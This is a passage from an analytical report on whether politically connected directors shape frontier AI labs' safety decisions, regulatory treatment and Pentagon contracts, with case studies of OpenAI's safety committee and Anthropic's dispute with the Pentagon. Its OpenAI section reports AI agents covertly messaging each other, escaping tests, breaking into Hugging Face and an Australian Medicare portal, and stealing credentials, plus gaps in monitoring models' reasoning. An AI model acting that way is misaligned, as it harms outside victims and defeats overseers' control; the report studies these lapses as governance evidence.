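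Comparing American and European regulators offers a useful check on the second prediction. A retired American general or a former White House official should have more influence in Washington than in Brussels. If American officials are lenient with a connected lab after an incident while the European Commission treats it like any other lab, influence is a plausible explanation. If both are lenient, the lab may just have handled the incident well. The check is imperfect because the American government could press the Commission on the lab's behalf.

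Outsiders will find it hard to run this check on state enforcement. The California Legislature exempted reports of critical incidents from the public records law, and this exemption protects details that attackers could use. The state will publish only an annual summary that combines the reports and leaves out names. A researcher could learn how many reports California received but not whether it followed up less firmly with a connected lab.

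### Influence before a law exists

Companies can also get lenient treatment by shaping the rules, and in AI there is more evidence of this than of lenient enforcement. SB 53 is the best-documented possible case of regulatory capture, in which officials come to serve the industry they are supposed to regulate. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that lawmakers weakened the bill after technology companies lobbied. A California State Assembly analysis lists some of the changes, which cut the maximum penalty from $10 million, limited some kinds of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm, and exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith.

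Proposals to require outside checks also failed. Wiener's earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required yearly audits and a way to shut a model down, but Newsom vetoed it in 2024. Lawmakers added mandatory outside evaluation to SB 53 in July 2025 but removed it before the final text. A similar requirement in New York met what CSIS calls fierce opposition and was also dropped. CSIS concludes that the heaviest proposals failed, while modest ones close to what the companies already did became law.

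This is consistent with capture but does not prove it. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the think tank AEI, argues that compulsory transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS also notes that a company may prefer a flexible rule without wanting to do less for safety. Illinois made audits compulsory, so the industry did not win everywhere. The weakening of the California bill is good evidence that companies influence legislation, but weak evidence about directors, because companies got these changes by lobbying, which any large employer in California can do.

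The federal testing framework is closer to what people mean by capture. The White House finalised it in August 2026 but had not published it by September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). Stan's *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (2026) reported that only big companies had read it, and that the preview largely left out open-source developers, who publish their models for anyone to use. A company that knows what the testers will look for can prepare for it. But here too, being large seems to have been enough to get early access. To show that connected directors matter, a study would have to find that labs with such directors saw the framework earlier, or had more say over its contents, than equally large labs without them.

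Labs and governments also come into contact because few people understand the subject. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) sets out how California should carry out SB 53, which lets companies design their own safety practices and has officials verify the results. By the time the report came out, one of its authors, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, had moved to Anthropic, and another had moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, which receives the incident reports. Dean Ball, one of its advisers, had moved to OpenAI. There is no sign that these moves distorted the report, which calls for stronger outside evaluation and fuller reporting to the government. But they suggest that a board seat is only one of several ways for a lab to know the people who apply the rules. If labs without connected directors have the same contacts through their staff, any difference between them and labs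 with connected directors will be small.

### The government as customer, regulator and rival

Most companies in the earlier studies dealt with one agency that bought from them and another that inspected them. The federal government buys from AI labs, decides where they may sell, and disputes their right to decide how customers use their models. Anthropic has faced all three. The Pentagon cut it off in March 2026 after a clash over military use, and in June the Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using its two newest models, so the company took both models offline. *Anthropic's IPO pitch has a new problem* (Roytburg, 2026) described investors weighing whether the government might shut down the company's main product overnight.

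The US government has no power to block a model for being unsafe, but it can use export controls to much the same effect. In the decision rule, the chance of an export-control order adds to the expected loss from releasing too early. David Linthicum, a technology analyst quoted by Roytburg, thought OpenAI might now be more cautious about releasing its next model. A political connection that made an order less likely would weaken that reason for caution.

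This depends on whether the government issues orders in response to real danger. Anthropic regarded the flaw that prompted the June order as minor, and dozens of security executives signed a letter calling the capability a normal feature of any model that writes secure code. If they were right, more testing might not have prevented the order. When regulation is this unpredictable, a lab gains little from delaying for more tests and a lot from knowing someone in the White House, even if every official means well.

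The government's several roles also complicate the prediction about contracts. An official disappointed by a lab's refusal over military use could later have a say in other decisions that affect the lab. A connected director might help repair the relationship, or might urge the lab to give in. The Pentagon also announced in June that it would use a range of AI providers instead of depending on one. If it does, most labs will gain contracts whoever sits on their boards, so the test has to use each lab's share of the Pentagon's work rather than the total amount each lab receives.

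### Rare failures and unmeasured risks

In the example, the lab's choice depends on whether testing cuts the risk by two points or three. The smallest cut that justifies a delay is the cost of delay divided by the loss the lab would bear:

- 2.0 ÷ 120 = 1.7 points with no connection,
- 2.0 ÷ 84 = 2.4 points with the 30 percent shield,
- 2.6 ÷ 84 = 3.1 points with the shield and the contract.

Nobody can measure the risk of a failure that has never happened to within a percentage point or two, so a board's estimate is largely a matter of judgement. A director who has spent years thinking about one kind of danger may shift that estimate more than the evidence does. This makes the prediction about security more important than its weak support might suggest. A board could overestimate the chance of theft and underestimate the chance of losing control, or the reverse, for a long time before anything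 proved it wrong.

It is also hard to test. When OpenAI's agents got into outside computers, that was a security breach for the victims and a loss of control for OpenAI, so an hour of committee discussion about it could count as attention to either danger. Cases where the two dangers call for different action would be more informative. Thieves can steal a model before its release as well as after, so a director who fears theft has reason to demand better security but not necessarily a later release. A director who fears what the model will do once customers use it has more reason to ask for a delay.

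Shareholders in any lab, with or without connected directors, cannot lose more than the company is worth. Anthropic was valued at nearly $1 trillion in June. If a severe failure did $3 trillion of damage, the victims or the state would bear the other $2 trillion or so, as when a bank fails. A connected director can therefore add protection only against failures small enough for the lab to survive, which are also the failures that regulators and boards could learn from.

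The Chinese companies in hazardous industries lost most of the benefit of their connections after a fatal accident. Something similar may happen at AI labs, because officials will not want to be seen helping a company that has just caused a disaster. This would limit the harm from favouritism if small accidents came before large ones, but it would help little if the first serious accident were the worst.

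### Founders, trustees and committees

Ex-military directors had no detectable effect on whether companies dismissed chief executives who also chaired the board. Founders of AI labs may be even harder to challenge. Anthropic's founders would hold a narrow majority of votes on most matters after its share sale, and Mark Zuckerberg controls most of the votes at Meta. The prediction about monitoring should therefore hold less well at labs than at the manufacturers studied. Where it does hold, directors will probably have more effect on what managers must test and report than on who runs the company.

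Some labs have given other people power to balance the founders. The trustees who elect most of Anthropic's board have no financial stake in the company, which should give directors some protection if they hold back a profitable model. *Anthropic's Safety Mission vs. Public-Company Pressure* (Frazier, 2026) is an interview with Roberto Tallarita, a Harvard law professor who studies unequal voting rights, about what would make a commitment to safety last when it conflicts sharply with profit. Removing financial interest is part of an answer, but a trustee without shares may still care about their reputation in Washington, and the trust's design doesn't address that.

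Anthropic's legal duty to balance profit against the public benefit could also change the sum. Take the second row of the earlier table, where the shield has cut the value of delay to $1.68 billion and the lab releases. The delay would also save outsiders an expected $3.2 billion. If the directors count each dollar of harm to outsiders as ten cents, the value of delay becomes

1.68 + 0.10 × 3.2 = $2.0 billion,

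which equals the cost. Any higher weight and the lab waits. Because the directors choose the weight, their own views matter more than at an ordinary company, and so does the choice of directors. Axios considered this duty a bigger deal than OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. For a single release, however, a committee with the authority to stop it probably matters more than a general duty to strike a balance.

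Outsiders can rarely observe how directors monitor managers, though the laws may help a little. From 2027, Illinois will require large labs to send employees' safety reports, and the company's responses, to officers and directors at least every three months, except to anyone a report implicates. Directors will then receive warnings that managers might have withheld. If boards still respond differently, the difference will depend more on the directors and less on what managers chose to tell them.

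### Rivalry with China

The Trump administration's main aim in AI policy is to stay ahead of China, according to CSIS, and it treats heavy regulation as an obstacle. The ice-cream maker and the blood-testing company were not subject to any comparable aim. A director who shares this aim may see a delay as harming the country as well as the lab. In the example, if the board valued the lost lead at another $0.6 billion, that loss would have the same effect as the lost contract. Officials who share the aim may also be slower to restrict a leading American lab, which strengthens the shield.

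The rivalry can also lead to more caution. A lab that releases or trains a powerful model without protecting it may be handing it to a foreign government. The administration's AI Action Plan calls for preventing the misuse and theft of advanced AI, and CSIS counted the word "security" in it 55 times. When Anthropic restricted the release of its Mythos model in April 2026 because the model could find software flaws, the White House briefly considered compulsory review before settling on voluntary review. So officials who generally favour speed will still accept a delay for security. A former general may find it easier to win support for a delay by citing security than by citing loss of control.

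Political changes might produce this pattern even if directors have no effect. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute, and the American one became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. If every lab now talks more about security, a lab with a retired general on its board will too, so the evidence supports the prediction only if that lab's attention has shifted further than its rivals'. State laws create pressure in the opposite direction, because they require large labs to plan for catastrophic risks, including a model that evades its developer's control, whatever the labs' directors think.

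### Why comparing the labs cannot settle it

Suppose there are seven frontier labs and three have connected directors. The number of ways to pick three labs out of seven is

(7 × 6 × 5) ÷ (3 × 2 × 1) = 35.

Suppose the three connected labs have the three largest shares of government work. If connections had no effect and any three labs were equally likely to be the connected ones, this would still happen one time in 35, or 2.9 percent of the time. So even the strongest possible pattern would only just pass the usual 5 percent significance test.

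Anything less than perfect fails. If the connected labs ranked first, second and fourth, two of the 35 groupings would do at least as well, which is 5.7 percent. And with four predictions to test, luck gets four attempts. The chance that at least one of them shows a perfect pattern by accident is

1 − (34 ÷ 35)⁴ = 11 percent,

if the four outcomes are unrelated. A researcher who decides afterwards whether an adviser or a trustee counts as a connection can try still more groupings. All of this concerns luck alone, and even a perfect pattern would not rule out selection.

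Counting releases or incidents instead of labs helps less than it seems to. Ten releases at each of seven labs give 70 observations, but releases at the same lab share a chief executive, a budget and a testing team. If the correlation between them is 0.5, the 70 carry about as much information as

70 ÷ (1 + 9 × 0.5) = 13

independent releases, and there would still be only three connected boards.

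Detailed evidence from inside one lab can be more useful. If a lab's share of government work rose only after a director arrived, and mainly at the agency where that director had served, selection would be a less convincing explanation than if the share rose at all agencies at once. A record of who asked for a delay, how managers responded and what the testers then found would show whether a director's expertise had affected the decision.

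## OpenAI: a former NSA director on the safety committee

OpenAI appointed Paul Nakasone to its board on 13 June 2024, a few months after he left government. He had led the NSA and US Cyber Command, the military force that attacks and defends computer networks. Events at OpenAI since then allow a rough first test of the four predictions about contracts, leniency, attention to security and monitoring of managers. The test is rough because OpenAI's legal structure, products and customers all changed over the same period.

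| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| January 2024 | OpenAI drops its general ban on military uses |
| 28 May 2024 | The board sets up the Safety and Security Committee (SSC) to give advice |
| 13 June 2024 | Nakasone joins the board and the SSC |
| September 2024 | The SSC gains the power to delay launches |
| June 2025 | The Pentagon awards OpenAI a contract worth up to $200 million |
| October 2025 | OpenAI restructures, and the SSC stays with the nonprofit parent |
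| 27 February 2026 | OpenAI agrees to supply models for the Pentagon's classified networks |
| July 2026 | OpenAI's agents break into the AI company Hugging Face |
| Early September 2026 | OpenAI releases its Astra model |
| 9 September 2026 | Paul Christiano joins the nonprofit's board and the SSC |
| 16 October 2026 | OpenAI's published cases of misbehaving agents reach 19 |
| 2 November 2026 | Dan Driscoll becomes an adviser |

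### Why OpenAI appointed Nakasone

OpenAI (2024) said that Nakasone's first priority would be the SSC, and it stressed protecting its supercomputers, its customers' data and its model weights, the files that contain a trained model. It also wanted to learn how AI could help hospitals, schools and banks defend against cyberattacks. It did not mention the risk of a model acting against its developer's wishes. This fits the prediction that directors from the military and intelligence agencies will concentrate on theft and outside attacks, but it is evidence of what OpenAI wanted from Nakasone rather than what he did on the board.

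OpenAI could already get expertise similar to Nakasone's without giving anyone a board seat. When OpenAI (2024) announced the SSC in May, it said it would consult Rob Joyce, a former head of cybersecurity at the NSA who was already advising the company. Unlike Joyce, Nakasone had a vote and a duty to oversee managers because he sat on the board. His appointment also brought OpenAI more publicity.

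Edward Snowden, who leaked details of the NSA's surveillance in 2013, criticized the appointment, writing "Do not ever trust OpenAI or its products" (Roytburg, 2024). His objection concerned privacy more than dangerous models. The Decoder pointed out that OpenAI had recently dissolved the team that worked on controlling future AI systems, so the company was adding a security expert soon after losing specialists in AI control. OpenAI partly made up for that lost expertise later that summer by appointing Zico Kolter, a Carnegie Mellon University professor who studies how to make AI models robust, to the board and the SSC.

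Nakasone was still a director in September 2026, according to a review by Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that had called OpenAI's restructuring a major loss for the public. The review did not list the SSC's members, but Fortune (2025) had named him as one of them in November 2025. He also works at Vanderbilt University, which described him in *Retired U.S. Army General Paul Nakasone appointed to OpenAI Board of Directors* (2024) as the founding director of its national defence institute, a research professor and an adviser to its chancellor.

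### How the committee works

The SSC began as a weak check on managers because it could only make recommendations to the full board, and one of the four directors leading it was the chief executive, Sam Altman, whose decisions it was supposed to review. Five of OpenAI's own technical and policy experts also sat on it. In September 2024 OpenAI made the committee independent of management. Kolter became chair, and the other members were Nakasone, Adam D'Angelo of the question-and-answer site Quora and Nicole Seligman, a former general counsel of Sony. Fortune (2024) reported that the committee could now supervise safety evaluations and delay a launch until OpenAI had dealt with the committee's concerns.

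These powers survived the restructuring of October 2025, in which OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation under the control of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records the terms on which the state agreed not to object:

- The SSC belongs to the nonprofit and has an approval right over the company's safety and security decisions.
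- It can halt a release even if the model passes OpenAI's own risk thresholds.
- Its chair does not sit on the company's board, but may attend all that board's meetings and receives its information on safety.
- On safety and security matters, the committee and the company's directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that highly capable AI benefits all of humanity. They may not consider stockholders' financial interests.

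The last of these terms would change the decision rule for an ordinary lab. When considering a delay, the SSC should disregard the loss of $2 billion in sales or of a government contract. It should compare the harm the delay would prevent with any public benefit of releasing the model sooner. Commercial pressure can still enter indirectly, because a director who thinks the world is safer with OpenAI ahead of its rivals, or with the United States ahead of China, can see a delay as harmful to the mission.

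For a long time nobody outside OpenAI knew whether the committee had ever delayed a model. Kolter told an interviewer in November 2025 that it could request delays but would not say whether it had. In May 2026 he testified at the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that the committee had formally requested a delay twice, and that its questions had held up a model on many other occasions. He also said that managers had not resisted, according to Not For Private Gain.

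Kolter's testimony is the best evidence that the SSC has real power. Two formal requests in about 20 months may understate its influence at a company that releases models as often as OpenAI does, because managers who expect the committee to object may postpone a release before it has to ask. Kolter did not say in his testimony which models the committee delayed, for how long, or whether the testers found anything in the extra time.

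The committee also has weaknesses. When OpenAI restructured, Nakasone, D'Angelo and Seligman also sat on the company's board, so they had to consider profits as company directors but ignore them as committee members. The members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public sign that the nonprofit employs anyone to help them oversee the company. OpenAI has not published the contract that gives the SSC its approval right or explained which decisions count as "safety and security".

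Nakasone does have one advantage as a monitor. Not For Private Gain listed no commercial ties to OpenAI or its market for him, but it identified them for six of the ten directors then on the nonprofit's board, including D'Angelo, whose company is a major customer.

### Military work before and after Nakasone

OpenAI opened itself to military customers before Nakasone arrived. In January 2024 it removed a general ban on "military and warfare" uses from its policy, but it still forbade customers to use its models to develop weapons. By the time it appointed him, it was working with the US military on cybersecurity, according to The Decoder. The policy change may help explain his appointment, since a retired general is more useful to a company that has decided to work with the armed forces.

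OpenAI won its first large defence contract in June 2025, a year after Nakasone joined its board. The Pentagon agreed to pay it up to $200 million for prototype AI tools. A month later Anthropic, Google and xAI each received a contract with the same ceiling, although Anthropic did not yet have a former official on its board. If Nakasone's contacts had been valuable in this competition, OpenAI should have received more than its rivals, but it only got its contract a few weeks sooner, which is a small advantage at most.

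The Pentagon relied more heavily on OpenAI after falling out with Anthropic. OpenAI reached its agreement on classified networks on 27 February 2026, hours after President Trump ordered an end to Anthropic's government contracts. Anthropic's removal explains the timing much better than Nakasone's presence on the board, where he had already served for 20 months. His reputation may still have made the Pentagon more comfortable with OpenAI as the replacement, but no public evidence supports that.

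OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) lists three uses the company would not allow and quotes part of the contract, but the quoted wording does not exactly match the list.

| OpenAI's red line | Published contract wording |
|---|---|
| No mass domestic surveillance | No "unconstrained monitoring" of Americans' private information; from 2 March, no intentional domestic surveillance, including with personal data bought from companies |
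| No directing of autonomous weapons | No independent direction of such weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control |
| No high-stakes automated decisions | No high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval under the same rules |

The contract's wording on weapons and automated decisions is narrower than the red lines, because it bans only what other rules already reserve for humans, and the Pentagon writes some of those rules. OpenAI replied that the contract refers to the laws and policies as they stood when it was signed, so later changes would not loosen the limits. In the published wording, however, only a 2023 directive on autonomous weapons has a date that would tie the contract to a particular version.

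Beyond the contract's terms, OpenAI runs the models in the cloud rather than on weapons or other field equipment, controls the software that screens requests, and has its own security-cleared staff involved. It can also end the contract if the Pentagon breaks the terms. These are real restraints if OpenAI is willing to use them, but using them would require it to give up revenue and a good relationship with the government.

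The March amendment also addressed the kind of worry Snowden had raised. The Pentagon affirmed that its intelligence agencies, including the NSA, would not use OpenAI's services under the agreement, and any work for them would need a new agreement. Nakasone's contacts should have been most useful at the two organisations he had led, and the amendment excludes one of them, the NSA. The exclusion may not apply to the other, Cyber Command, because it is a military command and not an intelligence agency.

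OpenAI's record gives little support to the prediction about contracts. Its military work grew after Nakasone joined, but the growth had begun earlier, and a rival without a connected director won equal terms in 2025. The main gain in 2026 followed a dispute in which he had no known part. It is unclear whether his committee reviewed the Pentagon agreement, and Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to disclose whether it did.

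### The agents' misbehaviour in 2026

The break-in at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, was the most serious test of OpenAI's oversight. It happened while OpenAI was evaluating how well unreleased models could hack. Not For Private Gain used OpenAI's technical report and other accounts to reconstruct how staff responded.

By May, agents that were supposed to work separately had found a way to exchange messages. A team at OpenAI noticed but did not understand what it meant. On 27 June, staff linked suspicious activity to the hacking tests but advised that the tests did not need to be stopped. The agents crashed an internal server on 4 July. OpenAI fixed the fault and resumed the tests three days later.

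Over a weekend that month, about 700 AI agents attacked Hugging Face, stealing internal credentials and copying private code. They also gained control of some of OpenAI's own research systems and read hundreds of its stored credentials. OpenAI took a week to realise that its models were responsible. By then, Hugging Face had announced the attack and reported it to the police.

Each of these decisions traded speed against safety. Stopping the tests in June would have delayed work on a new model, but continuing them exposed other companies to a risk that staff had some reason to suspect. The staff may have thought the danger was small from what they knew, but the server crash was a second warning. Three days was not long to find out why agents had done something nobody had asked them to do.

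Other cases came out slowly. On 16 September OpenAI published six incidents, the first reports under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). It was also introducing a new internal process for reporting safety problems (Fried and Sabin, 2026, *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*). OpenAI published four more incidents in October, bringing the total to 19, most of them from May or June. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), the company rated two of the four "critical" but did not discover or disclose them for months.

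In June an OpenAI agent breached a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, but the government heard about it only in September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The prime minister said the direct effects were minor but called the incident "completely unacceptable". The main failure was in monitoring if OpenAI did not know about the breach in the meantime, and in disclosure if it did. Legal reporting deadlines help mainly with disclosure, because they usually start when a company discovers an incident.

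Studies of company accounts suggest that politically connected firms volunteer less information. OpenAI's publication of 19 damaging cases is an apparent exception, but the company was under heavy pressure. Hugging Face had already made the worst incident public, and executives at other AI companies were demanding details. On 26 August, OpenAI published its technical report and an investigation by two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, but members of Congress still complained about what the company had left out. OpenAI's openness in the autumn is therefore weak evidence of what it would disclose if nobody else knew about an incident.

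### What the committee knew

If managers kept the early warnings from the SSC and faced no consequences, that would count against the prediction about monitoring. It would count even more heavily against the committee if its members had heard about the message exchange in May or the crash in July and let the tests continue. Not For Private Gain could not establish whether either happened.

In July, OpenAI said it was investigating "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee" (Fortune, 2026). Overseeing the review is a proper job for the committee, but it is awkward for the members because a thorough review would cover whether they had received warnings and how they had responded. A reviewer who didn't report to the committee could ask about that more freely. Сизов noted that by mid-September Kolter had not commented publicly on the incidents, and OpenAI had not answered a question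 from the news site TechCrunch about his view of them.

Even a full account of the committee's work might not show what Nakasone contributed. No public record shows how he or any other SSC member voted on a release, which questions he asked, or whether he supported the two formal delays. He and Kolter were already members when the committee gained its power over launches, so there is no earlier period when it had that power without a retired general as a member.

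The delays fit one part of the prediction, that connected directors need real power on a committee. But an AI researcher chaired this one, and he is at least as plausible a source of technical objections as a former general. The incidents show that control over releases may not extend to earlier stages. The agents escaped during testing, before anyone needed the SSC's approval for a launch. The SSC's written mandate also covers development, so it could have asked about the test conditions if it knew that something had gone wrong.

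### How officials treated OpenAI

OpenAI drew hostile attention in Congress despite Nakasone's presence. On 10 September Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported that Josh Hawley, a Republican senator who chairs a homeland security subcommittee, was opening an investigation. He called OpenAI's handling of the hacking test "reckless" and objected that it had redacted important details. Casar, a Democratic congressman, told OpenAI that its answers to his questions were insufficient and that it had failed to release the agents' logs. Senator Mark Warner, who had warmly praised Nakasone's appointment, could do less to help because he had lost his committee chairmanship when the Democrats lost the Senate in 2024.

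State officials' responses to OpenAI have been mixed. Florida's attorney general sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 over alleged deception and harm to the state's residents. In California, a watchdog called the Midas Project claimed in February that OpenAI had broken the state's new AI safety law by releasing GPT-5.3-Codex without following its own safety plan, which OpenAI denied. Fortune (2026) reports that the California attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. Prosecutors normally decline to comment on such questions, so the response doesn't show whether the office is being lenient.

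The best evidence of softer treatment comes from the federal executive branch. In June the Commerce Department restricted two of Anthropic's models over a flaw. OpenAI's agents broke into another company in July, yet OpenAI released Astra in early September. This difference would support the prediction if both labs had started on the same terms with the administration, but Anthropic was already in open conflict with it, while OpenAI had agreed to work with the Pentagon and was on better terms. Officials might have favoured OpenAI just as much if Nakasone had never joined its board.

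Commerce was also acting on a flaw in models that customers were already using, whereas the Hugging Face attack happened in OpenAI's own tests, and the company could argue that it had fixed the conditions that allowed it. A fairer comparison would use the break-ins by Anthropic's and Meta's models that came to light in the same summer. Not For Private Gain judged those less serious than OpenAI's, so equal treatment by officials would suggest leniency towards OpenAI.

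### Theft and loss of control

OpenAI did slow down for safety in August, when it paused many training and testing jobs until they met stricter security rules. It had determined that Astra models might have a "critical" level of hacking ability. The new measures included isolated test environments, limits on network access, stronger protection of model weights and more monitoring. OpenAI restarted its largest training run on 28 August and released Astra about a week later.

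A committee concerned mainly with theft might have asked for these measures, but so might one concerned mainly with loss of control, because isolation both keeps intruders out and stops agents from escaping. The attack on Hugging Face would also have pushed any board in this direction. So the pause is evidence that OpenAI will accept a delay after a serious incident, but it is little evidence for or against the prediction that directors like Nakasone give more attention to security.

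Monitoring what models do would be a better test, because it matters more for preventing loss of control than for preventing theft. OpenAI admitted that the software it uses to check models' written reasoning had not run on the tests that led to the attack. The Information later reported concerns that a technique in Astra made the model cheaper and more capable but harder to monitor. If that is accurate and the SSC approved the trade-off, its priorities would largely fit the prediction. Nobody has published the committee's reasons for letting Astra go ahead.

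OpenAI's written rules have the same ambiguity. Its Preparedness Framework, the policy for deciding when a model is safe to release, dates from April 2025, although OpenAI said it would review it at least once a year. The policy was supposed to set out safeguards before any model reached a critical level, but Not For Private Gain complained that OpenAI was devising them for Astra as it went along. In May 2026 the company also published a narrower document, the Frontier Governance Framework, to comply with Californian and European law. It applies largely to models OpenAI releases to others, whereas the older policy also covers models it uses internally, which is where the 2026 attack began. California can fine OpenAI for breaching the narrower document but not the older one.

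### Paul Christiano and Dan Driscoll

Christiano has worked in government, but his connection is of a very different kind from Nakasone's. He led research at OpenAI on aligning AI with human interests from 2017 to 2021, helped to develop a widely used method of training models on human feedback, and later tested frontier models for the government. When he joined the nonprofit's board, Christiano put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4 percent over the next year and 15 percent over the next three. Those figures imply that the risk rises after the first year, to an average of

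1 − √(0.85 ÷ 0.96) = 5.9 percent

in each of the two years that follow. He warned that the numbers were rough statements of belief and not the output of a model. They also concern AI as a whole, so a short delay at one lab would remove only a small part of the risk. Still, a director who believes them will want strong reasons before approving a model that is harder to monitor.

Reports disagree about whether he kept his government job. Axios' *OpenAI adds AI safety official to its board* (2026) said he "served" as a senior adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which suggests that he had left. But the OpenAI Foundation described him as a current adviser and said he would recuse himself from all matters related to OpenAI and from all model evaluations. The Foundation's version is more convincing, because he would have no need to recuse himself if he had left.

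Working with CAISI while serving on OpenAI's safety committee makes his position more like that of the German regulators who sat on company boards while still in office. The resemblance is limited because CAISI tests models by agreement with the labs and cannot punish them. His recusal also keeps him from helping to test his own company's models, which would be the most obvious conflict. But his CAISI colleagues may still hesitate to criticise a lab whose safety committee includes someone they work with. On the other hand, he knows what government testers look for and could notice if OpenAI's own tests were easier.

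Christiano's appointment also helped OpenAI meet a deadline. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) summarises the restructuring terms, which required at least two directors of the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, including Kolter, to be off the company's board by late October 2026. Christiano joined the Foundation's board, but the Foundation made him only a non-voting observer on the company's, although Axios reported that he was joining both. He can therefore vote on whether a model is safe without having to vote on the company's commercial plans.

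Driscoll, the former Secretary of the Army, cannot vote on either. OpenAI created a role for him as senior counsellor on national security modernisation, with a particular focus on American allies. He led the Army when OpenAI won its 2025 contract, though the Pentagon's digital and AI office ran that programme. Because he has a recent connection to one service and no seat on the SSC, his appointment could help separate the value of contacts from the effect of a director's oversight. If OpenAI's work for the Army grows faster than its work for the Navy and the Air Force from November 2026, his contacts or his knowledge of the Army would be a likelier explanation than the board's actions.

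## Anthropic: a former White House official and a dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic appointed Chris Liddell to its board two weeks before President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using the company's models. Liddell had been a deputy White House chief of staff in Trump's first term. If political connections protect a lab, his should have helped, but the dispute behind the order had begun months before he joined.

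| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | The Pentagon awards Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million |
| Autumn 2025 | The Pentagon asks Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its models |
| 13 February 2026 | Liddell joins the board |
| 24 February 2026 | Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gives Anthropic three days to agree; Anthropic publishes a revised safety policy |
| 27 February 2026 | Trump orders agencies to stop using Anthropic's models; Hegseth calls the company a supply-chain risk |
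| 4 March 2026 | Anthropic receives the formal designation |
| 26 March 2026 | A federal judge in California blocks the measures for the time being |
| June 2026 | The Commerce Department restricts Anthropic's two newest models |
| 27 August 2026 | The California judge rules the Pentagon's measures unlawful |
| 25 September 2026 | An appeals court in Washington upholds a designation under a different law |
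| 26 October 2026 | Anthropic files to sell shares to the public |
| 5 November 2026 | METR, an outside evaluator, publishes a review of how fast Anthropic's AI is improving |

### Why Anthropic appointed Liddell

When Anthropic announced the appointment, its president, Daniela Amodei, praised Liddell's record in technology, public service and governance. Bloomberg Government highlighted his key role in taking General Motors public. Fortune (2026) reported in March that Anthropic had recently raised $30 billion at a valuation of $380 billion and would probably go public soon. A company in that position has good reason to want a former chief financial officer who has been through a large share sale. The General Motors sale also involved the government, because the US Treasury owned most of the company beforehand.

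There is also evidence that Anthropic had a political motive for appointing Liddell. In October 2025 David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, publicly accused Anthropic of fearmongering. The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic brings on policy heavyweight from Trump's first term* (2026) noted that the company was paying both Republican and Democratic lobbying firms. Anthropic had hired several former Biden officials, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) treated Liddell's appointment as an attempt to look bipartisan. Anthropic used it that way too when it responded to The Daily Wire for a story about the Biden-era hires, pointing out that it had recently put Liddell on its board.

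Anthropic had several links to Republicans besides Liddell. Fox News listed Roy Blunt, a former Republican senator, among the members of Anthropic's national security advisory council. Anthropic also explored taking money from an investment fund led by Donald Trump Jr., according to people who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer.

Anthropic probably wanted both Liddell's financial experience and his political background. If it appointed him partly because relations with the administration were already bad, he would look harmful in a before-and-after comparison, because the trouble he might have helped with came just after he joined.

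### The two limits

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the US District Court for the Northern District of California, describes the dispute in detail. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's model, Claude, since 2024. The terms for military users allowed offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these limits and could not directly see how the Pentagon used the model.

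In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to replace its restrictions with permission for "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of the restrictions but kept those two. On 9 January Hegseth told his department to put similar wording into every AI contract. A week later, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth jabs Anthropic over safety policies* that Hegseth had been referring to Anthropic when he criticised models that "won't allow you to fight wars". Liddell joined the board four weeks after that report.

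Anthropic said in its *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* that it was keeping the limits because it did not think current models were reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons and it regarded mass domestic surveillance as a violation of fundamental rights. Defence officials answered that the limits were unnecessary because both uses were already illegal, according to Semafor's *Anthropic’s investors don’t have its back in its fight with the Pentagon*. If so, the limits would have barely restricted the Pentagon. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, did not accept that the law was enough, and had told the Pentagon that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address.

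Anthropic could easily afford to lose the contract. It was worth at most $100 million a year, and at the rate of the company's revenue in the third quarter of 2025 that was

100 ÷ (4 × 1,382) = 1.8 percent

of annual sales. The defence contractors in Wang's study depended on the Pentagon for a far larger share. But Hegseth also threatened Anthropic's business with other companies. At a meeting on 24 February he called its concerns "understandable", then said that if it did not agree by 5 p.m. on 27 February he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or might use a Korean War-era law, the Defense Production Act, to compel it to supply its models without the limits. Amodei publicly refused on 26 February.

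Anthropic therefore accepted a large commercial risk to keep a limit on how customers could use its models. Lin's account of the talks names Amodei and the company's head of policy, Sarah Heck, but no outside director. Liddell might have supported the refusal, argued for a compromise or had little say after less than two weeks on the board.

### What the designation covered

The law Hegseth cited, section 3252 of the US code on the armed forces, lets him exclude a supplier from sensitive national security systems. It defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or subvert such a system. Before using this power, he must consult procurement officials, determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and notify Congress.

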